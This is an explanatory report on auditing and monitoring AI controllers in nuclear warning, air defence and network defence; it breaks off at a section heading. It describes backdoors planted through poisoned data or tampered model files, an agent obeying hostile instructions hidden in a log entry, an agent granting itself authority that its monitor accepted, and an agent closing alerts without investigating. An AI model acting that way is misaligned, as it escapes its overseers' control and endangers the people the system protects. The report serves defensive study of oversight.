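# Behavioural auditing of AI controllers in nuclear, airspace and cyber defence

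## What are AI controllers in defence, and what does it mean to audit their behaviour?

Armed forces use software to watch for missile launches, tell aircraft from missiles on radar and hunt for intruders on their own networks. A growing share of this software uses machine learning, so it derives its rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them. An AI controller is an AI system whose outputs direct actions in a defence system or determine them in practice. The term includes systems that only recommend actions. A monitor is a separate mechanism that observes the controller and raises an alarm when the controller's behaviour departs from what is expected. A behavioural audit checks what the controller does, continuously or at intervals, against a stated standard of expected behaviour.

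The standard can be an envelope or a baseline. An envelope is the declared set of roles, conditions and actions within which the controller may operate. For example, a network-defence agent might be allowed to disconnect laptops but never a mail server. A baseline is a statistical record of how the controller normally behaves and how much that behaviour varies, for example that it disconnects between two and nine laptops on a working day. A deviation is behaviour that is outside the envelope or improbable under the baseline, whatever its cause.

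Armed forces already test systems before fielding them, so the case for auditing in service depends on what those tests miss. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them. Agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools, weakens all eight. For example, an agent that keeps a memory is no longer quite the same system that testers examined a month earlier. Testers also have to assess its trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and actions on a task, which is much harder to sample than single answers. The review leaves out rule-based software and classical machine learning, so its findings apply only partly to systems such as a fixed missile classifier, which stays the same between updates even though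 the airspace it monitors changes.

Little about fielded military AI is public. Much of the evidence on auditing comes from older automated weapons and from civilian or laboratory AI.

### What AI does today in the three settings

AI has a modest documented role in nuclear warning. Existing systems use semi-automated software to detect and track possible launches, and human operators still interpret the results, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile, reducing false tracks. Agahi also suggests that AI could monitor sensors by searching their readings for patterns that point to broken equipment.

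Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that carries information to leaders and orders to forces. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity had continued. Other sources suggest wider ambitions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the services makes the integration of NC3 one of its five lines of effort. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to run throughout NC3 but stay out of the decision to use the weapons. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is entering systems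 meant to predict a launch before it happens. This is a reporter's reading of contracts and commanders' remarks, so it deserves less weight than an official account.

There is no public evidence that any nuclear power has delegated a launch decision to AI, but this is only moderately reassuring because governments keep these programmes secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses delegation as a future possibility, notes that several states have given assurances against it, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch. It also suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

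Air and missile defence has relied on automation for decades. The American Patriot and Aegis systems both have automatic engagement modes that do not rely on modern machine learning. Most of the newer AI is still being procured. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to fuse radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, allows at most five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, with two seconds preferred. The unit also requested alerts that can feed an analyst, a human supervisor or a fully automated workflow. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, wants AI integrated with future space-based interceptors and plans a demonstration by 2028. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space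 and missile threats* (2026) lists two partnerships between defence contractors and AI firms. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI as increasingly a decision-support tool, but Lockheed sells such tools. None of these sources documents a machine-learning controller in a fielded battery.

AI agents already work on US Army networks, according to Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command. The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the agents train, then operate in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and then enter the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where humans check their work and retrain them. Eubank said that so far no agent had strayed, but that claim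 is reliable only if the command's checks would detect one that did. He also said that the command reduces the guardrails step by step as the agents learn, so an auditor has to know which limits were in force on which day. A larger scheme, Project Griffin, had so far narrowed more than 100 industry submissions to two.

Another programme, Agent Network, cuts across these settings. The US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, announced it on 25 June 2026. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The announcement states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and promises testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but it gives no results. MeriTalk's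 *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses will include predictive targeting.

### Why a system that only recommends still counts

The assurance about Agent Network is that a commander formally makes the decision. The commander could realistically have decided otherwise only with enough time and information.

In a hypothetical case, a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second appears on radar 60 kilometres from an air base, and the battery must fire before the missile comes within 20 kilometres. The crew has 160 seconds (40,000 m ÷ 250 m/s). If eight objects arrive together, it has 20 seconds for each, minus the time the data take to reach the screen. A ballistic missile at two kilometres per second covers the same 40 kilometres in 20 seconds. A crew can reject a recommendation in 20 seconds, but it can hardly work out its own.

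Conventional targeting suggests how fast armed forces now want to operate. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that two AI and data platforms had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Even spread over the whole period from the start of February to the hearing in mid-May, that is more than 120 targets a day. Stanley also writes that the time to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours, so "seconds" probably describes one stage of the work.

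A common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s and that critics still raise this concern about the AI versions. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US Military Academy less susceptible than the general public. This is evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey the machine, but it does less to address the problem of the 160 seconds. A sceptical officer with no second source of information and no time to find one must still choose between the machine's answer and a guess.

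If "controller" includes systems that only give advice, the term could cover every map and radar display. A workable test is to treat a system as having determined the action, and audit it, if a different output would probably have led to a different action and the crew had no practical way to reach its own view first.

### One decision, from sensor to effect

Safety engineers describe such arrangements as control loops. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures to keep a system within its safety constraints. Analysts using the method look for causes in each part of the loop: the sensors, the controller's decision rule, the controller's internal picture of the situation, the actuators that carry out commands, and the delays between them. The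 battery above has all of these, and a monitor could be placed at any of them.

The radar turns echoes into a track, which holds an object's position, speed and height. A monitor at this stage reads the raw data and can compare it with data from a second radar. This may reveal a failing sensor, but it doesn't show how the controller interprets the data.

Next the controller classifies the track as a cruise missile and recommends an engagement. A monitor beside it can read the classification, the confidence score and the time taken. With deeper access, it can also check that the software files match the approved version, or read the model's internal signals. If the controller is an agent, the monitor can read its trajectory, the sequence of steps it took. This matters because steps that are each permitted may together produce a result that nobody approved. How much a monitor can read depends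 on what the buyer asked for. The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, all of which a monitor could use.

The crew then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A monitor can record how often the crew overrides the controller and how long each decision takes. A jump in overrides may be the earliest sign that something has changed. A run of approvals after two seconds each suggests that human review has stopped working as a check.

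The launcher is the last stage. A monitor placed just before it can compare each command with the envelope and hold back any that fall outside, such as a shot into a closed civil air corridor. After a shot, the monitor can compare the result with the prediction. Outcomes are the best evidence, but a battery in peacetime produces almost none.

Wherever it sits, a monitor that draws on the same radar feed as the controller will share its blind spots.

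### How the behaviour goes wrong

A malfunction is a deviation that nobody intended. A compromise is a change that an adversary deliberately makes to the controller, its inputs or its instructions. The main ways each can happen are below, with invented examples.

| Route | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | A classifier trained on desert data drops slow, low tracks over the sea | Malfunction, unless an adversary arranged the conditions |
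| Software fault | An update confuses feet with metres in one altitude field | Malfunction |
| Bad sensor data | A failing radar channel, or a jammer, produces ghost objects | Either |
| Poisoned training data | An adversary slips in mislabelled examples, and the model learns to class one type of drone as a bird | Compromise |
| Tampered software | An intruder swaps the model file for an altered copy | Compromise |
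| Hostile instructions in retrieved text | A network agent reads a log entry that an intruder wrote, and follows the order in it to ignore one address | Compromise |
| Misread objective | An agent with orders to reduce open alerts closes them without investigating | Malfunction |

Poisoning and tampering can both plant a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. A misread objective is a different problem because no component has broken. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Adversaries also have increasingly many routes of attack, since much of the computing and telecommunications on which command systems now depend is civilian-owned and outside defence ministries' direct control, as RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) observes.

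The two kinds can look the same from outside. Suppose the battery's controller begins to rate small, slow aircraft as harmless. The cause could be a new type of drone unlike anything in the training data, or an adversary who poisoned that data. The outputs, the scores and the crew's overrides might be identical in both cases.

A malfunction and a compromise still call for different responses. After a malfunction, the crew switches to the fallback (the simpler controller, procedure or human crew that takes over after an alarm), engineers find the fault, and other batteries keep operating unless they share it. After a compromise, the adversary may have timed the failure to come just before an attack. Every battery with the same software is suspect, and restoring last week's backup may restore the backdoor too. Shutting the controller down may even be what the adversary wanted. Mistaking a malfunction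 for a compromise is also harmful. In a nuclear crisis, telling leaders that an enemy has tampered with the warning system, when in fact a cable has failed, could push them towards escalation.

### Two layers of error

A false warning occurs when the controller, or the warning system itself, mistakenly reports an attack or a hostile object that does not exist. For example, warning software may identify a spent rocket stage falling back to Earth as an incoming warhead.

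A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports a fault in a controller that is working correctly. Suppose a large exercise triples the air traffic over a region. The controller handles it correctly, but the monitor reports a fault because its baseline contains no day with that much traffic. A miss occurs when the controller is faulty or compromised and the monitor gives no alarm or gives it too late.

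Writers on nuclear warning, including Agahi, commonly use "false alarm" to mean a false warning. The difference matters in an audit because a warning's accuracy does not by itself show whether the controller is compromised. A sound controller will sometimes issue a false warning. If its designers accepted one false track in every 10,000, a single false track is ordinary behaviour, and a monitor that raises no alarm about it has not made an error. A compromised controller can issue correct warnings for months before its backdoor is triggered. The most dangerous combination may be a true warning and a false alarm from the monitor at the same time, because the crew then has an apparent reason to disregard a real attack.

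How far a crew should trust an alarm depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of checked periods that contain a real fault or compromise. If these are very rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor is good. The monitor's usefulness also depends on the detection delay, the time from the start of a deviation to the alarm. If the controller of the battery above starts to fail as the missile appears, an alarm that takes longer than 160 seconds arrives after the last moment to fire.

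## What counts as expected behaviour?

A monitor needs a standard to detect deviations. For a defence controller, the standard can come from three sources: the limits that people have written down, the physical limits of the equipment and the objects it tracks, and the record of the controller's past behaviour. The written and physical limits make up the envelope, and the record is the baseline. Each catches faults that the others miss, but a controller can be consistent with all three and still make a bad decision.

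### Written limits

An auditor can usually rely on limits that are already written down. Rules of engagement state when force is allowed, and other orders state who may authorise an action, where it may take place and how soon it must happen. The criteria that Patriot software uses to tell missiles from aircraft are also written limits. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that such obligations already bind military staffs. They add that a force that buys its models from a vendor usually can't retrain them but can control the interface through which an agent acts, so they put their monitor there.

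Some limits are much harder to translate into software than others. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a language model that helps to run a checkpoint. One forbids pursuit outside the perimeter without authorisation, which a monitor can check with a map, a position and a list of authorisations. Another requires the model to fall back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. To check this second rule, the monitor would have to judge intent itself, which is the hard part of the controller's job.

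The length of written rules is also a problem. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes an effort to prove that an unmanned aircraft's control system follows the Rules of the Air, a British regulation of about 15,000 words. Several passages are ambiguous, and translating the whole document into logic was not practical.

Models do not always follow the rules they are given. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents in simulated retail and airline customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. The researchers then rewrote the policies as rules about the order of actions, such as "authenticate before accessing data", and had a separate program check each proposed action before it ran. Conformance rose to 100% for both models, which also completed slightly more tasks.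 The 100% measures conformance to the rules as the researchers wrote them. The setting is civilian and both models are now old, but the case for a check outside the model also applies to defence.

Written limits can catch an act that nobody has seen before, because they need no past data. They are weak against a series of steps that are each permitted but harmful together. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent that arranges medical evacuations obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list's free text to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permitted, but the sequence misuses the protective emblem. In the researchers' tests, a check applied to one action at a time missed two-thirds of the nine simulated attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate missions. A useful rule therefore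 has to take earlier actions into account.

### Turning one rule into a check

One simple rule for the air-defence battery in the previous section would be not to recommend engaging a track unless the battery has tried twice to identify it and a human has confirmed. The battery identifies an aircraft by sending a coded radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers automatically.

The English leaves a good deal open. It doesn't settle how long an attempt stays valid, whether two queries in the same second count as two, or whether the human confirms the track's identity or the decision to shoot. Suppose the staff decide that the queries must be at least 5 seconds apart and no more than 60 seconds old, and that an officer must afterwards confirm the track as hostile. For a track k and a time t in seconds, the rule becomes:

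recommend(k, t) is allowed only if there are times t₁, t₂ and t₃ with

- query(k, t₁), query(k, t₂) and confirm(officer, k, t₃)
- t₁ ≥ t − 60
- t₂ ≥ t₁ + 5
- t₂ < t₃ < t

Every condition concerns past events, so the monitor can check them all at the moment of the recommendation and hold it back if any fails. Kekatos and colleagues write their launch rule the same way, allowing an evacuation flight to leave only if clearance and launch authority both arrived within a set window. They also checked this and their other time-based rules with an independent program, which flagged the same six moments as their own monitor.

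Here is an invented log for one track.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Radar forms track 417 |
| 12 | First query, no reply |
| 19 | Second query, no reply |
| 31 | Officer confirms track 417 as hostile |
| 33 | Controller recommends engagement |

The queries are 7 seconds apart, the older one is 21 seconds old, and the confirmation falls between the second query and the recommendation. The log therefore passes, but it would have failed if the second query had been sent at 15 seconds.

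Now suppose that track 417 is an airliner with a dead transponder. Both queries failed because the transponder was dead, so the second added no information. The officer had 12 seconds to decide, saw that the controller had already labelled the track hostile, and confirmed the label. The controller has followed every clause, yet it is recommending that the battery shoot down an airliner. The staff could add a clause that requires a check against civil flight plans, which would cover this airliner but not one that has left its planned route.

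In aviation too, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) trace failures to the safety requirements themselves. They state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against those requirements. Their example of a requirements failure is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measures the angle between wing and airflow.

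The rule also depends on a reliable log. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent could issue itself the authority it needed, and the monitor accepted it. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each authority. They also found three tools that produced a forbidden result without going through the check. In the battery, the third condition is useless if the controller can write to the confirmation log. The log can also be wrong if two aircraft cross and the radar software swaps their track numbers, because queries sent to one aircraft will then count for the other.

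### Physical limits

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a viability domain, a region of operation within which a system stays safe. Nuclear plants have such protection envelopes, which limit pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow. A protection system can enforce these limits using a few measurements, without a detailed model of the reactor core.

For air defence, the equivalent is a model of how aircraft, missiles and interceptors can move. Suppose the controller classifies a track as an airliner, but two radar positions taken 10 seconds apart are 12 kilometres apart. That implies a speed of 1,200 metres per second, more than three times the speed of sound, so either the classification or the radar data are wrong. The model can also test recommendations. Suppose the controller recommends firing at a cruise missile that is 40 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres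 per second. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, the two meet after 32 seconds, 32 kilometres from the battery. If the interceptor's range is only 25 kilometres, the recommendation is premature.

In a network, expected behaviour can be defined by the layout. Kekatos and colleagues put terrain and data links into a single graph and calculate what can reach what. In one of their examples, an aircraft must land at least 4 kilometres from a threat along any exposed path. A landing zone 3 kilometres away fails, but one 2.5 kilometres away passes because hills cover the only approach. The same calculation shows when a newly opened data channel would allow a medical record to reach a forbidden server, before the record moves. A similar test could check whether a network-defence agent would cut off a headquarters by disconnecting one machine.

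Physical limits are useful because they hold in war as well as in peace, but many wrong actions are physically possible. Track 417 flies at an airliner's speed and an interceptor can reach it, so this check also passes. If an enemy weapon manoeuvres in a new way, the model could make the opposite error and reject a track that the controller has followed correctly.

### How much variation is normal

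A baseline can reveal a change that nobody foresaw and that breaks no rule, such as an agent taking 40 steps to do a job that used to take 12. But the auditor first has to know how much the controller's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, distinguish variability, stability and robustness. Variability is how much the output changes when the same input is repeated, stability is how much it changes after a small change in the input, and robustness concerns inputs at or just beyond the edge of the design conditions. A missile classifier that always gives the same answer to the same data has no variability, but it is still unstable if a tiny change in measured speed changes its answer. Agents can vary in the actions they take as well as in their results. *Towards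 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures outcomes, trajectories and resource use separately, and notes that varying sequences of actions make it harder to audit compliance.

Published measurements differ widely, and all of them come from civilian tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent based on Claude Sonnet that attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. A second campaign ran the same configuration on 50 of those tasks and found that 46% of them varied between runs, against 25% in the first, so even the estimate of normal variation was unsteady. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, was far more consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026). Out of 50 computer tasks repeated five times, it fully succeeded on 40 in every run and on five in none. An auditor can't apply a figure measured on one controller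 to another.

Richard and colleagues, who reviewed military testing practices, want testers to measure the variation between identical runs before anything else. Testers would run the same task repeatedly with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory held fixed, and record every trajectory. A monitor can't treat a change smaller than the spread of these results as evidence of a fault. They also warn that a steady overall success rate can hide severe instability in particular tasks.

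Detecting a small change in behaviour can take many runs. If single results have a standard deviation s, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of coding agents on a set of 500 problems. Detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of one point took about 36, or 18,000 attempts. This is feasible for code, but a missile battery can be tested that many times only in simulation.

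### War is the condition with the least data

A baseline drawn from ordinary service mostly records peacetime behaviour. Suppose an air-defence battery operates for 1,000 days without an attack and its controller never recommends an engagement. When an event has not occurred in n independent periods, the upper 95% limit on its rate is approximately 3/n, here 0.3% a day. This limit applies only to days like those in the record. If eight cruise missiles appear on day 1,001 and the controller correctly recommends eight engagements in under three minutes, its behaviour is extremely improbable under the baseline.

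Suppose instead that an adversary has altered the controller so that it ignores the missiles. It then recommends nothing, as it did on the previous 1,000 days. A monitor that used only this baseline would raise a false alarm about the uncompromised controller and miss the compromised one.

The obvious remedy is for the monitor to estimate how likely eight recommendations are given eight fast, low tracks, rather than how common they are on an average day. This helps a good deal, but only if there is a record of similar raids. Exercises and simulations can supply one, but the enemy in them is the one the designers imagined. Developers of self-driving cars have an easier task, because they can declare the weather, road types and speeds a car is meant for and then sample from that list. Richard and colleagues consider using this method for military command and conclude that a contested operational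 space is hard to describe in this way. Even for civilian systems, Larwood and colleagues call the validation of these declared domains an open research question.

Part of the baseline should still hold when war breaks out. The share of tracks on which two radars agree, or the time the controller takes to classify a track at a given load, shouldn't depend much on whether the tracks are hostile. A baseline restricted to such quantities would cover much less of the controller's behaviour but produce fewer false alarms, although jamming could still disturb them. Physical limits also still apply, but written limits may change suddenly. Governments often issue new rules of engagement when fighting starts, and a monitor that still enforces the old ones will flag lawful orders.

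### What military testing takes for granted

All three standards work best on a controller that stays the same, but an agent with memory and tools changes over time. Richard and colleagues collected their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and held about a dozen interviews with experts. They derived the eight assumptions by asking what each practice presupposes about the system under test.

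| What testing assumes | What memory and tools change |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one sample can stand for its class | The agent combines tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources while it runs, and retrieved text can act as an instruction |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | New tools and subagents can join after certification |
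| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent divides its goal into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange text that they write on the spot, so there is no specified interface to test |
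| A human can supervise the system | The agent leaves less time to intervene and gives the operator more to watch |

Auditors should pay particular attention to the assumption that test results stay valid. Armed forces usually retest a system after a declared change, such as a new software release. The review describes an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent also passes on its own earlier inferences without marking them as such, so the incoming officer can't tell what a sensor detected from what the agent concluded. The accumulated memory changes the agent's behaviour, but nothing prompts a retest because there is no new version. The test evidence becomes outdated while the configuration records still describe an unchanged system. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence current, but the navy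 would lose the continuity it wanted. The review suggests setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### Reprioritisation or goal drift

Changing objectives are harder to audit because a commander's assistant is supposed to adapt. In another scenario in the review, an agent coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters. It translates high-level direction into guidance for each level and reorders priorities as the campaign develops, without waiting for a request.

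Suppose an AI agent moves air-defence cover from a port to a bridge. The commander would want this change if new intelligence shows that the enemy will strike the bridge next. But if the agent has misread the commander's intent, the same change is goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned objective. The order looks identical in both cases. Units lower down then adjust their plans to it, which spreads the uncertainty through the hierarchy.

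Language model agents have drifted from their assigned goals in laboratory tests. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required adaptation over a long period and when the researchers applied adversarial pressure, though some held to their goal much better than others. The drift seems to occur partly because agents increasingly continue patterns from their own recent history as that history grows. The models dated from 2024 and the tasks were not military, so the results show that drift can happen but are weak evidence of how often a current command agent would drift.

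Richard and colleagues divide the diagnosis into finding what caused the change and judging whether it was warranted. Detailed logs can show which memories and reports the agent used while making its decision, but they don't prove which ones affected it. Testers can get better evidence by changing one memory at a time and keeping everything else constant. The review also discusses keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when certified and feeding it a sample of the live inputs.

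In the example, if the frozen copy also moves the cover to the bridge, the new intelligence is probably the cause. If only the agent in service does so, its accumulated memory is the more likely cause. Neither result shows whether the move was right, because the memory may contain a legitimate order from last week, and both copies may misread the commander in the same way. Someone who knows what the commander intended still has to judge the move, which is much easier if the commander wrote down which changes of priority the agent may make alone.

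### Why only narrow claims hold up

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented record can't support a broad claim about how an agentic command system will behave. Narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature. One is that the agent is trusted within a bounded mission envelope, meaning one declared role, such as advice or planning, under stated conditions. Others are that testers can recognise a bad trajectory even when the final answer looks fine, that software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they take effect, and that the range of variation between runs has been measured.

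A broad claim about the battery would be that its controller is safe for air defence. A narrow claim would be that a stated software version, starting with empty memory, never broke the two-query rule in 2,000 simulated raids drawn from a declared set. In that case, the version's true violation rate within that set is probably below 0.15%, by the 3/n approximation. No number of runs would establish the broad claim, because nobody can describe all the situations the runs would have to be drawn from.

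Even a perfect score can be weak evidence. Kekatos and colleagues' full monitor stopped all nine of their hand-written attacks, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 29.9%. They then generated 400 varied scenarios for each of two military settings, and the upper limit on the miss rate fell to 1.8%. But the scenarios were variations on seven families that the researchers had designed, so the 1.8% limit does not cover kinds of attack they had not thought of.

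The review relies on public documents and on interviewees found through personal contacts. It infers the strain on testing methods from descriptions of agents rather than from tests, and many of the remedies it discusses have appeared only in preprints and have not been tried under military conditions. Classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, so the conclusion applies only to what armed forces have published and can't be used to judge any particular system in service.

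## How does a monitor detect a deviation?

A monitor can check a controller against written limits, physical limits and its baseline. It can also compare the controller's inputs with the training data or the controller's outputs with those of a second system. Each comparison produces a verdict or a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

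### Checking actions against rules

A rule checker reads the controller's actions as they occur. An agent's actions are mostly tool calls, which are requests to read a file, query a database or send a command. The checker sorts each call into a category, such as "deletes data" or "makes a payment". It then looks up the earlier events that the rule mentions to decide whether the rule permits the new action. It outputs yes or no and, if the answer is no, the condition that failed, so an operator knows at once what caused the alarm. The two-query rule for the air-defence battery is checked this way.

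The logic is exact, but the record it works on may be incomplete. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through an existing rule-checking program. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Five general rules required an approval before any risky action. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, because in AgentDojo the user writes only once, at the start. Every payment therefore broke the rule, and the checker did no more than a list of risky actions would. Approval rules could work on records like those of customer-service agents, which have to ask before they change anything. In recordings of such agents,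 users had given permission beforehand in 52.5% of runs.

A more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's records, did better. On the banking tasks, it cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs. An attacker who can write to the records can also defeat the rule.

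A monitor can also make errors when it classifies calls. Kekatos and colleagues at first identified approvals by the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a checker that blocks a forbidden call and reports the missing step to the agent. The checker uses a language model to label tasks and tool outputs written in ordinary language, so a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict even when the rule is precise.

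### Comparing motion with a physical model

For a radar track, the monitor can predict the next measurement and subtract the prediction from the actual measurement to get a residual. Suppose a cruise missile 40,000 metres away is flying straight at the battery at 250 metres per second, and the radar measures its distance every second. The monitor predicts 39,750 metres, but the radar measures 39,840, so the residual is 90 metres. If a working radar's errors have a standard deviation of 30 metres, this residual is three standard deviations.

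A working radar with bell-shaped errors produces a residual at least that large about once in 370 measurements, which is every six minutes on this track. The monitor can reduce these false alarms by combining measurements. It divides each of the last ten residuals by 30, squares the results and adds them. For a working radar, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. Ten residuals of 45 metres each give 22.5, so the monitor would flag them even though none would stand out alone.

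A large residual means the model and the measurement disagree, but the reason could be a faulty radar, a software error or a missile that has just turned. Small residuals don't prove that the system is working correctly, since an adversary may have falsified the measurements to fit the model.

The clearest published example from a defence-relevant system concerns adaptive radars, which change their beams and signals while they operate and have too many possible configurations for engineers to test them all in advance. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for designing monitors for these radars, developed at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Engineers first state the monitor's purpose, the inputs the radar component should be able to handle and the outputs they can measure. They then ask whether the monitor can check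 the requirement directly. If it can't, they look for a surrogate, a measurable quantity that tracks the one they care about. If there isn't one, they look for a known symptom of failure, such as a rise in false detections when the weather is outside the design conditions. If there is no symptom either, they have to redesign the radar to expose more data. They also decide what to store for later analysis and when to alert the operator.

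Cox and colleagues illustrate this with a radar detector that must not report too many false detections. The monitor can't count these directly because nobody knows the targets' true positions. But detections of a real target form a smooth path, while false ones scatter. The monitor therefore predicts each position from earlier ones and uses the difference between the predicted and reported positions to calculate the probability that the detection is real. It then uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each possible number of false detections is. The detector passes if the calculated probability that no more than 1.8% of detections are false is at least 95%.

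In a simulation, 8 of 1,000 detections were false, well within the detector's limit. The monitor still needed about 800 detections to reach 95% confidence. At one detection per second, that takes more than 13 minutes, but the battery's crew has 160 seconds. Pooling many tracks would shorten the wait, and Cox and colleagues want an estimator that needs fewer samples. They demonstrate the method on a single artificial track, which doesn't show how it would perform on a working radar.

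A monitor can also use a model to warn of danger before anything has gone wrong. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider an aircraft that uses cameras to watch for vehicles on the runway. Their monitor keeps a probability for each possible arrangement of vehicles and updates it with every observation. It calculates the risk that the aircraft will come too close to a vehicle within a set number of steps. The probabilities in the model are uncertain, so the monitor keeps a range for each and reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. In tests on simulated autonomous systems, these monitors were more accurate than monitors trained directly on the same amount of data without a model. The designers had to list the possible states and movements beforehand, which is easier for vehicles at an airport than for enemy aircraft.

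### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can measure how unfamiliar a controller's inputs are, even though in service it lacks the correct answers it would need to measure the controller's accuracy. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. One simple version turns each input into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the controller's neural network, and calculates the distance to the nearest training example. Suppose 99% of ordinary tracks lie within 2 units of a training example, and a new drone lies 5 units away. The monitor flags the drone as unfamiliar, even if the classifier gives a high probability that it is a bird.

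*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking for each place where bad data could enter a system, including where one network feeds another. Its example is a medical system that combines heart traces, ultrasound images and patient records, where a monitor on only one of these would miss problems in the others. The paper also recommends testing the monitor with deliberately altered data. Researchers have disputed the reported accuracy of many detectors meant to catch inputs that an attacker designed to fool a network.

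Unfamiliarity is only loosely related to error. The monitor may raise a false alarm about a new type of airliner that the controller classifies correctly. The controller may also misclassify an ordinary-looking track without triggering an alarm. Poisoned training data are a particular problem, because a monitor that learns from the same data will treat the poisoned examples as familiar.

A controller should at least change what it reports when an input is unfamiliar. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a component should state the conditions under which its output is reliable and report "unknown" or "degraded" when those conditions no longer hold. For the battery, "unknown, one radar channel degraded" would be more useful than "airliner, 62%". The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't measure how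 often this would help.

### Comparing systems of different design

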